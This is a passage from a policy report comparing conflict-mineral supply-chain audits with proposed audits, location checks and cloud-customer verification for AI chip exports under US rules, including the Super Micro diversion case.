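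ITSCI disputes the UN's estimate of 120 tonnes a month, which would come to 960 tonnes from May to December, because the amount of tantalum ore it tagged rose by only 300 tonnes in 2024. Global Witness answers that smugglers were already active before M23 took the mines, so some of the Rubaya ore was part of the earlier total. It also suspects that some coltan left Rwanda without tags, because other countries reported importing more Rwandan coltan than Rwanda reported exporting. Production records for individual mines would help settle the dispute, but ITSCI refused to give them to Global Witness, citing confidentiality.

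All eight smelters that process Rwandan coltan had passed RMI's audits, according to a summary published with Amazon's response (2026) to the investigation. Global Witness concluded that at least five of the seven main Rwandan exporters bought coltan from Rubaya and sold it through middlemen to smelters in China and Kazakhstan. The audit summary does not show that all eight smelters bought coltan from Rubaya.

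The ITSCI tagging scheme did catch some misconduct. In 2025 it reported 70 incidents involving implausible quantities or misused tags. Since 2024 it has suspended or expelled six coltan exporters, a mining company and a tantalum smelter, though it reinstated one of the exporters within days and another after three months. At least two of the suspended exporters now work with a rival scheme, Better Mining. Traders told Global Witness that both had bought conflict coltan while working with Better Mining. Better Mining denies tagging any and says Global Witness has not provided evidence that such ore entered its system.

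Exporters' own visits to suppliers are not very reassuring either. In an earlier case, the Rwandan exporter African Panther denied buying smuggled coltan and said it had visited 48 of its 70 suppliers in 2024, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Global Witness investigation strongly suggests that conflict coltan from DRC*. The company did not name the suppliers or say which mines the coltan came from. Even if every visit took place, a visit can show that a mine is working, but not whether it produced everything sold under its name.

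Manufacturers drew different conclusions. Business and Human Rights Centre's *DRC* reports that Ericsson said the smelters conformed to RMI's standard and that it would review the specific cases. Apple had already told its suppliers that their smelters must stop buying these metals from Congo and Rwanda, because it doubted that industry certification could still provide the necessary checks. ITSCI (2026) stressed that RMI's audits do not certify minerals as conflict-free and that companies using ITSCI's information remain responsible for their own due diligence. A manufacturer may thus rely on a smelter audit that is based partly on ITSCI's tags, even though ITSCI tells companies to judge the risk for themselves.

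### Effects on trade and avoidance

Audits can change behaviour without catching anyone, because a smelter that expects an audit may avoid risky suppliers. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) examines the effect of the Dodd-Frank Act's disclosure rule for conflict minerals, and summarises a study by Moreau-Kastler of tin, tantalum and tungsten exports from Congo and its neighbours before and after the law.

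Those exports fell by 76%, about the effect of a 25% tariff, and shipments to countries other than the United States fell too. Smelters elsewhere apparently decided that Central African ore was too costly or risky if they wanted to keep American customers. The law also revealed much more of the industry. Companies named 1,041 smelters and refiners in their first years of reporting, compared with about 180 that the OECD or American authorities had publicly identified before.

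Some of the trade took another route. Moreau-Kastler compared the legal systems of 191 territories to identify "legal havens", whose laws make it easy to hide who owns a company or where goods came from. The share of the region's exports that went to these havens rose by 15.7 percentage points, and the havens sent more of their own exports to countries where American firms have many suppliers. The policy note attributes about 24% of the fall in exports to this diversion. If the region had exported 100 tonnes before the law, 76 would have disappeared from the usual routes, and about 18 of those would have gone through havens. Elsewhere the note describes the 24% as a share of all the regulated trade, which would mean 24 tonnes went through havens.

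Avoidance was greater near the most violent areas, where due diligence mattered most. It was also profitable because prices at the mine fell by about 16% in the countries covered by the law. A trader who could disguise the ore's origin could buy it cheaply and sell it to the same customers as before.

The fall in exports is good evidence that due diligence requirements change what companies buy, but weaker evidence that they protect anyone. According to the note, it is unclear how much of the lost income would have gone to armed groups and how much to local communities. Trade statistics also miss smuggling like that at Rubaya. The law covers Rwanda as well as Congo, so coltan smuggled across the border appears in the figures as an ordinary Rwandan export.

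### Who found the failures

| Failure | Who found it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ore labelled with the name of a mine where nobody was mining | UN investigators, 2012 | No mining at the named source |
| Ore from unapproved mines in ITSCI bags | Global Witness, 2021 fieldwork | Interviews, video, mine output compared with tagged ore |
| Rwandan production figures too high to be believable | UN Group of Experts | National statistics, geological studies and ITSCI's own records |
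| Rubaya coltan with ITSCI tags | Global Witness, 2026 | Traders' accounts, trade data, a laboratory result |
| Misused tags and implausible quantities | ITSCI, 2025 | Its incident monitoring |

None of these findings came from a smelter's auditor. Judging auditors by this record is somewhat unfair, because campaigners publish their discoveries and have little reason to investigate a smelter that quietly dropped a bad supplier after an audit. Nobody can calculate a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many contaminated shipments auditors examined. Still, if audits often caught laundering, at least one of the eight smelters handling Rwandan coltan would probably have failed. All eight passed, so a buyer cannot use the results to decide which of them to avoid.

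The auditors' main handicap was that they looked too far down the supply chain. Laundering happened when someone tagged a bag of ore, several transactions before it reached the smelter. Later documents all repeated the same false statement, so they agreed with one another, and checking more of them would have made little difference.

Investigators did better when they compared records from independent sources, such as a mine's output and the number of tags issued in its name. An auditor could make the same comparison without special legal powers, but would need records for each mine, which ITSCI treats as confidential. The OECD's instruction to consult UN experts and civil society should also have helped. By 2025, an auditor of a smelter that bought Rwandan coltan could have learned from the UN experts that large amounts of it came from Rubaya. If the auditor knew this and still passed the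 smelter, the failure was one of judgement more than detection. Passing the smelter is easier to defend when the criterion is based on its procedures, because it may have followed them all.

The most direct evidence came from traders who knew where the coltan came from because they had sold it. They told campaigners, who had no power to suspend them. They would have had good reason to lie to an auditor whose report could lose them their customers.

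Physical tests can check where ore came from without relying on anybody's word. German scientists developed a test that compares the ore's chemical composition with samples from known mines. Global Witness reports that most specialists regard this "fingerprint" as highly accurate, but that Rwanda questions its reliability and has repeatedly refused to use it. As a result, nobody has ever used the test for its intended purpose, though it cost millions of dollars to develop. Rwanda collects a 5% tax on mineral exports, including any coltan that comes from Rubaya.

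## Designing a chip audit that can detect missing hardware

A chip auditor, unlike a smelter's auditor, can test the goods directly, because a processor either works or doesn't. An auditor who only reads files in the seller's office loses that advantage.

### Procedures, hardware and users

A chip auditor may have to check separately whether the seller followed its procedures, whether the chips are present and genuine, and whether the declared user is the real one. A distributor with complete paperwork would pass a process audit like the OECD's even if servers were missing or the buyer was a front for a prohibited company. A careless distributor might be missing half its paperwork even though its customer was honest.

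The auditor should therefore report a conclusion on each question and identify any question they did not examine. A single "pass" encourages readers to assume the auditor checked more than they did, as already happens with smelter audits.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an audit of procedures might work for chips. For each customer that buys more than a set number of chips, the exporter would upload a report from an accredited auditor or screening firm to a BIS website. Software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find large customers with no report, and BIS officers would review the riskiest cases. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective. The comparison with shipping records is probably the most useful part, because it does not depend on the exporter's own list of customers.

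An inspector on a site visit can partly determine who uses the chips by asking who employs the technicians, who pays for the electricity and who signed the lease, then comparing the answers with the seller's file. Remote users will appear only in the operator's usage records.

### How well each check should work

Avellar and Grunewald also rate six ways to find out where chips are.

| Check | What the auditor does | Rated effectiveness |
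|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Follows a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low |
| On-site inspection | Counts and examines machines at the declared address | High |
| Fixed cameras | Watches the machines through secure cameras at the site | Medium |
| Directed walkthrough | Tells staff over live video where to take the camera | Medium |
| Random return | Asks the holder to send in particular chips at short notice | High |
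| Delay-based location | Times a chip's replies to servers in known places | High |

The researchers considered three kinds of adversary: a well-resourced organisation with links to a state, a company that buys through shells or intermediaries, and a broker that exists mainly to supply prohibited users. A check rated "high" would be difficult for all three to evade. A sophisticated actor could get around a "medium" check, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" check alone. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods, so nobody knows whether a "high" check catches 95% of diversions or 60%.

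The other checks depend on document tracing for a list of the machines that should be at a site, even though it deserves its low rating as a way to catch liars. To build that list, the auditor confirms that the sale had any licence it needed, then matches the order against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the receiving warehouse's log.

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the auditor its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspector checks the staff's identities, picks machines at random, compares their serial numbers with the inventory and makes sure they work. On-site inspection is the most intrusive of the six checks and is expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for risky exports and cases where another check has found something odd.

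Video costs less, but the auditor sees only what the camera shows, and AI can now generate convincing footage in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that cryptographically prove which device recorded the footage, each in view of another. During a walkthrough, the auditor can also make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack. These precautions help, but a remote auditor still cannot touch the equipment.

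With random returns, the auditor doesn't have to travel. The holder gets perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline must be short so that a chip returned on time was probably already in the country. A return within the ten working days allowed by the example contract terms would show that the buyer could still obtain the chip, but not that it had been at the declared site. A seller that wants to check location should shorten the period.

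The burden on honest operators looks tolerable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 2,000 chips already replaces about nine a year. BIS could lend the operator a spare while it examines a chip. The embassies would have a harder time because they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a false chip.

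### The Super Micro case

A criminal case provides the best evidence so far about inspections. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the defendants sent Super Micro servers to China and showed non-working replicas at a company audit in August 2025 and at a later US Commerce Department inspection.

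Much of this is still an allegation. Willy Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea establishes his own guilt, but not every detail of the indictment or the guilt of the other two defendants. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, according to EconoTimes. Steven Chang, who ran the company's Taiwan business, remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and they describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. They say the defendants tried to pass the government inspection, which leaves open whether they succeeded.

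If the allegations are true, an audit of procedures would probably have found little wrong. The defendants allegedly supplied false records that named the Southeast Asian buyer as the end user, so Super Micro's file would have looked complete. The compliance team also counted the servers, but its exact figure of 2,107 did not expose the alleged diversion and would have reassured readers of the audit report.

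Switching on a single machine would have exposed a non-working replica. Advanced AI chips each contain a unique secret key, which they can use to prove their identity to an inspector's computer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers first, then using this electronic proof, called attestation, as confirmation. A warehouse may not have enough power for servers that draw ten kilowatts each, but the auditor only needs to start a few and could take those to a laboratory. A random return request would also have worked, since the buyer would have had to produce a working chip.

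The auditor could also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse at all. At a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, 2,107 eight-chip servers could earn about $800,000 a day. A delay can have an innocent cause, such as a data centre opening late, but the buyer should be able to document it.

A location check would have given a less direct warning. The replicas could not have responded to it, but neither can a genuine server that is still in its box. The seller could make the check useful here by requiring every server to report its location within, say, sixty days of delivery and treating continued failure to report as a red flag.

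None of these checks would have recovered the first shipments. Prosecutors say servers worth about $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, about three months before the company's audit. A better audit in August could have stopped later sales. Only staggering deliveries and testing each batch would have limited the loss in the spring.

### How many machines to test

An auditor at a large site has to work from a sample. If a tenth of the servers are missing or false, a random check has a 90% chance of landing on a good one. The chance that every check lands on a good one falls to 81% with two checks (0.9 × 0.9) and about 5% with 28, so an auditor who makes 28 checks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one problem. If *m* is the share missing or false and *n* is the number of checks, the chance of finding at least one is roughly 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The true chance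 is slightly higher because the auditor doesn't test the same machine twice, and the figures below allow for that.

| Missing from a site with 2,107 servers | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 211 servers (10%) | About 28 |
| 95 servers (4.5%) | About 64 |
| 21 servers (1%) | About 280 |

The middle row corresponds to 760 H200s, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A company could choose its sample size by deciding the smallest loss it must detect and working backwards. A sample of 28 servers would very probably reveal a loss if a tenth of the servers were missing, but would have only a 25% chance of doing so if 1% were missing. Four visits with fresh samples would raise that chance to about 68%.

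If an inspector needs 15 minutes to test a server, they can test 28 servers in a working day and 280 in nearly two weeks. Several inspectors could share the work. Software could also query many running machines at once, so an active data centre should be much quicker to check than a warehouse.

The table assumes that each check can tell a real server from a false one. If a check recognises a false server only half the time, the auditor needs nearly 60 checks instead of 28 to detect that a tenth of the servers are missing. If it never recognises one, the auditor could examine all 2,107 servers without finding any missing. Super Micro's auditors were allegedly deceived in this way. When every server is a replica, one check that reliably recognises replicas is enough, so an auditor with limited time should improve the test before enlarging the sample.

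The auditor must also choose the machines on arrival. If the operator proposes which racks to open, the sampling arithmetic no longer applies. A single missing server doesn't prove diversion, since it may be away for repair or recorded under a mistyped number. It should lead to a full count and a request for the repair records before anyone accuses the operator of a crime.

### How much BIS can inspect

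BIS already inspects some exports after delivery. Its analysts choose risky shipments, and export control officers then visit the buyers to check whether they still have the goods and are using them as declared. In the 2024 financial year, BIS approved 174 checks in China and Hong Kong, against about 1.79 million exports, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That is about one check for every 10,000 exports. This rate covers goods of every kind, so the rate for AI chips may differ.

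The inspector general looked at 642 checks that BIS approved between 2020 and 2024 and found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. The goods in those 23 were worth about $1.75 million, less than the price of ten AI servers, so the direct loss was probably small. The delays may have mattered more. Half of the other 76 checks had been open for over a year. In 13 cases BIS had failed to add a Chinese company with an unsatisfactory result to its watch list, so the company could apply for more American goods without extra scrutiny.

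Managers learned of the backlog from the inspector general. Their computer system cannot alert them to overdue checks, so they have to open each record to see its status. BIS accepted the recommendations to monitor checks more closely, and it plans to replace the system. Those changes should help BIS finish the inspections it starts, but it will still conduct few of them.

### Private auditors under BIS supervision

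In March 2026, Onni Aarne and Grunewald proposed in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers of AI chips hire private auditors to do much of this work. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their inspection plans and penalise those who did not carry them out. It could require an audit as a condition of a licence, or exempt an export from licensing if the buyer used an approved auditor. Accounting firms, industrial testing companies and new specialists could compete for the business.

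By one estimate, 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, provided that auditors visit larger sites more often. At that rate, two million chips would need 1,680 visits a year, more than the roughly 1,500 end-use checks that BIS carries out worldwide each year on controlled goods of all kinds.

Suppose a chip's site has the same chance of a visit each month, independent of other months. For a 95% chance of at least one visit in six months, the monthly chance must be about 39%, since the chance of no visit is then 0.61⁶ ≈ 5%. The chance of detecting a diversion is also 95% only if the auditor always recognises one when visiting.

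Now suppose that a visit detects a diversion half the time. The monthly chance of detection falls from 39% to just under 20%, and the six-month chance falls to 73%. This calculation assumes that the visits are independent. If they all share a blind spot, a concealment that works once will work every time, and repeating the visit won't raise the chance of detection.

| How often a visit recognises diversion | Six-month detection if each visit is a fresh chance | Six-month detection if all visits share the blind spot |
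|---|---|---|
| Always | 95% | 95% |
| Half the time | 73% | 48% |
| One time in ten | 21% | 10% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to what happens when every auditor follows the same checklist, because an operator can prepare for every inspection in the same way. BIS could reduce this problem by approving plans that use different methods. For example, a site might get a count in March, a request to return two chips in June and a test of running machines in September.

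Small losses are even harder to detect. If 1% of a site's servers are missing and each visit checks 28 servers with a perfect test, the chance of detecting the loss within six months is about 46%. Audits are also likely to be weaker at small sites. In the simple model, 70 visits a month can reach 39% of a million chips only if the average visit covers about 5,600 chips. Auditors would therefore spend most of their time at large data centres and might go years without visiting a reseller with five servers.

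Aarne and Grunewald put the cost of inspections at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the purchase price. At nearly $3,000 a visit, that might pay for a flight and a day or two of an inspector's time but would leave little for laboratory tests. They call their estimate an upper bound because competition should lead auditors to find cheaper methods, but it could also lead them to do less. Even visits that cost ten times as much would add only 0.05% to the price of the chips, so buyers can afford much better inspections than the estimate allows for.

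The programme would also need government staff. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set it up in two to five months and six to 14 could run it. That seems feasible for an agency of BIS's size. The recent backlog suggests that BIS should have a reliable way to track the auditors' reports before the first ones arrive.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

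Under this proposal, the importer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the importer. The threat of a BIS penalty only partly offsets this, because BIS can easily prove that an auditor skipped a visit but would struggle to show that an auditor who made every visit should have noticed a problem.

The best-known experiment on this problem took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half the plants for a reformed system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the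 measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

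The results are strong evidence against letting chip importers choose their auditors, but they do not show how to detect replica servers. The auditors in Gujarat could measure the pollution but had reasons not to report it, and better incentives made them more honest. An honest inspector who cannot tell a replica from a real server will still report that it is real, no matter who pays the fee.

Compulsory audits may also attract less experienced auditors. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, found that mandates created demand from smaller companies with little reason to buy an audit voluntarily, and that smaller audit firms with less experienced staff met that demand. A reseller that wants only a certificate will look for the cheapest accredited auditor. BIS could set a minimum standard for the tests, but it cannot make a reseller want a thorough audit.

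Outside auditors aren't necessarily better than a company's own. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand found auditors for its suppliers' factories. Judged by the violations recorded, the brand's own employees did the best audits. A brand that fears for its reputation has a reason to inspect suppliers closely, but a chip seller has more mixed motives because it could lose a large customer if it discovers that chips are missing. In-house auditors also need to be protected from the influence of the people they inspect. EconoTimes reports that, according to the Super Micro indictment, one auditor was staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

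It would be sensible for chip importers to pay into a fund in proportion to the number of chips they hold, and for BIS to assign auditors from an accredited list and rotate them. BIS would then reinspect a tenth of the sites, about 84 a year per million chips, soon after the auditor's visit. Auditors' bonuses should depend on whether their reports match the second inspection, because a bonus for every diversion found would give them a reason to make false accusations.

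BIS could also measure how often auditors recognise false hardware. It could place a few replicas among the real servers at a willing data centre and send in an auditor who didn't know about them. Fifty such trials would give a rough detection rate for each method, which is more useful than a judgement of "high" or "medium". Auditors would also have a reason to test the machines properly at every site, because any site could be a trial.

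### What nuclear inspectors do differently

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators keep accounts of their material, and inspectors measure samples and compare the results with the accounts. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency's benchmark quantity for plutonium is about eight kilograms, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Chip auditors have no agreed equivalent, although 760 H200s would be a reasonable start. Chip accounts should be easier to check than nuclear ones, because servers can be counted exactly, while measurements of powders and liquids always have some error.

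An audit can account accurately for the chips at known sites and still miss chips held elsewhere. In the 1980s, the IAEA relied heavily on inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country. Chip auditors could likewise check customs figures, electricity use and offers of servers on the Chinese grey market, which may give the first sign of chips that never reached a declared data centre.

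### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Automatic location checks could fill the gaps of weeks or months between visits. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is probably no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away.

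A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow one may just mean the network is busy, so a slow or missing reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove diversion. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that capable adversaries could defeat the check, and recommend a registry and more landmarks to make this harder. The check also cannot identify who uses the chips. It is cheap, at under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks.

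Congress may soon require something of the kind. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Act had not become law as of 5 December.

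The chip industry mainly objects that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

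Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia has publicly confirmed that it is developing location checks based on communication delays. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100. It also complains that the industry wants proof at global scale before any law requires global use, a condition that nobody could meet. The checks therefore look feasible but untested at scale, since a prototype cannot show how many false alarms a million chips would produce on ordinary networks. A trial at a few dozen data centres would answer much of that question within months.

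Foreign customers may also object. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the concern that foreign governments could distrust American chips that report their location, and buy from other suppliers. The risk is real, especially if customers suspect that the American company receiving the reports can also control the chip. The draft bill examined in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* tried to address this concern by excluding consumer hardware and prohibiting features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. A seller could also reassure customers by letting outside experts inspect the software and collecting only the chip's identity and reply times.

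The bill may require less than either side expects. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, but lets it choose among location signals, inspections and statements from companies. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not say they must be random. An operator that knows the date of an inspection has time to prepare for it. If the department accepted companies' own statements, a seller might comply without anyone examining a chip. However, the committee's wording appears to let the department require unannounced visits and tests of working machines.

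## Checking who uses chips that stay where they were sold

Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys 1,000 H200s, installs them at the declared address and rents them all to a company in Shanghai. An inspection and a location check would find nothing wrong, but the Shanghai company's engineers could log in over the internet, train a model and download it.

The Shanghai company could also own the operator through a holding company in Singapore. It would then control the chips without appearing as a customer, and the inspector would still find every chip in place.

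### What the law allowed before November 2026

For the first four years of the chip controls, Chinese companies could usually rent remote access to chips they were forbidden to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed that position in 2014. The regulations covered transfers of hardware or software, and a customer who logs in to someone else's machine receives neither.

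Military work was a narrow exception. BIS warned in May 2025 that chip sellers, cloud providers and American engineers might need a licence if they knew that a model trained for a Chinese company would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few customers would tell a cloud provider that they planned such a use. BIS also said it might blacklist foreign companies that trained such models, even if they had broken no rule.

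The headquarters rule of November 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. But when BIS restated the rule in May 2026, it added that bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

### What changed on 19 November

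BIS's new rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them to certain customers, but BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. BIS will decide applications case by case.

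An operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence for the change of use. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. BIS also disallowed its usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement.

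Operators that already supplied this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts users see on shopping sites and social media, are exempt.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H200s from an independent operator in Malaysia | Generally no licence | Licence required |
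| It rents 500 H200s instead | Generally no licence | Below the remote access threshold |
| It rents 1,000 H200s for a shopping site's recommendations | Generally no licence | Exempt from the remote access rule |
| It rents chips for military intelligence, and the operator knows | Licence could be required | Licence could be required |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips | Licence required | Licence required |
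| A Chinese-owned company in California buys chips and uses them there | No export, so no licence | Probably the same |

The table includes the word "generally" because BIS may not agree that all the earlier rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion should get legal advice before assuming its old contracts are safe.

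The rule also gives foreign governments a reason to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. A Malaysian official who had no local law to enforce in October may now worry about the country's access to chips. It is uncertain whether BIS would carry out this threat against a friendly government.

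### Chinese-owned buyers in California

A week after the rule was published, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026), they are RiCloud AI and Aivres, and the US government has accused neither of wrongdoing.

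RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose, is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners, which gives it priority access to chips, software and technical support. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, identifies RiCloud's parent as Yuxing InfoTech and reports that Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as domestic in its public filings. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that the other company changed its name after the United States blacklisted its Chinese parent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that Chinese-owned companies in the United States leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

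Nvidia may be right to describe the RiCloud sales as domestic. A sale from one Californian company to another is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, so the licence requirements do not apply, whoever owns the buyer. The later deals in Southeast Asia are more likely to have needed a licence, but that depends on the date, the country and who owned the recipient.

The November rule probably does not close this gap. BIS refers in one place to data centres "wherever located", but it describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres, and they still depend on an export or a foreign transfer. A Chinese parent might therefore be able to use its American subsidiary's chips over the internet without anyone needing a licence under this rule. If Congress or BIS wanted to forbid this, they would have to do so explicitly.

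CBS drew on dozens of corporate filings and court records, which suggests that a seller with a competent research team could have found the same owners. BIS had advised sellers since May 2025 to look into the ownership of domestic customers as well as foreign ones. But knowing who owns a data centre does not show who uses its chips. A Chinese-owned data centre in San Jose could rent every chip to American start-ups, while a front company for a Chinese laboratory could rent all the chips in an American-owned one. Faisal also mentions that RiCloud's chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university, which is even weaker evidence of who uses the chips. To find that out, somebody has to examine the operator's customer records.

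### A procedure for cloud providers

A cloud provider can cut off a customer during a rental, but it has to keep checking customers because their owners or purposes may change after they open an account.

The provider first verifies the customer by tracing its owners up to the ultimate parent, as a careful chip seller would, and recording who pays. It also asks whether the customer will resell the computing power, because the November rule covers indirect access. A reseller should have to name any customer that takes more than a small amount of computing power. The provider should also look for accounts that claim to be unrelated but share a payment card or an administrator's login key. Operators can also have several names. For example, BIS blacklisted six affiliates along with Megaspeed (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

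Next, the provider records which chips it allocates to each account, by serial number, with the start and end times. An auditor can then check whether the records account for every chip. A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If customers used 500,000, repairs took 20,000 and the chips stood idle for 100,000, then 100,000 chip-hours are missing, the equivalent of about 139 chips running all month for an unrecorded user.

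At the end of each month, the provider totals the computing used by each ultimate parent company. Totaling each account separately would be too easy to evade, since a company could split its use among ten subsidiaries' accounts.

It then compares the total with the customer's declared purpose. Before the November rule, Avellar and Grunewald suggested that cloud providers could make this comparison if BIS began to regulate cloud access. They gave a low rating to checking a declared use against a company's line of business, but a provider can also see how much the customer actually uses. If a retailer with 40 employees says it needs chips for a customer service chatbot and then runs 2,000 of them at a steady load for six weeks, the provider has good reason to ask questions.

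If the answers are unconvincing, staff escalate the case to someone who can suspend the account without the sales department's consent. The provider should freeze the customer's files rather than delete them, so that an honest customer can resume work after a few days but a dishonest one cannot download a half-trained model. If the provider concludes that it is serving a Chinese company above the threshold, it must stop or obtain a licence.

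Avellar and Grunewald give a medium rating to "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor examines how much capacity a provider has supplied to each customer. The auditor could also test the first step by trying to rent 1,000 chips through a newly formed company with a hidden owner. A provider that accepts the order within an hour probably does not check its customers carefully.

### Counting the operations

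The total amount of computing that a customer has used follows from four numbers:

> operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The peak is the chip's maximum speed according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves, and active seconds are how long it runs.

At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, roughly the speed of an H200 working on 16-bit numbers, together perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform about 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶, the level above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to a model.

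Two of the four numbers are easy to get wrong. An H200 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the peak speed must match the number format the customer uses. The "utilisation" on a provider's dashboard often means the share of time a chip was doing anything at all. A dashboard may show 100% for a job that achieves 40% of peak speed, and a provider that put 100% into the formula would report a total two and a half times the true figure.

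A provider that cannot measure true utilisation can still calculate, from rental records alone, the maximum number of operations a customer could have run. In the example, 1,000 chips cannot have performed more than 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that number format, however efficient the customer's software was.

The November threshold, by contrast, measures capacity rather than accumulated use, so a customer that rents slightly less than 12 million units stays below it indefinitely. At 40% utilisation, that much hardware would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold therefore does much more to prevent a quick, very large training run than to limit what a customer can do over several years.

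### Dividing the work among providers

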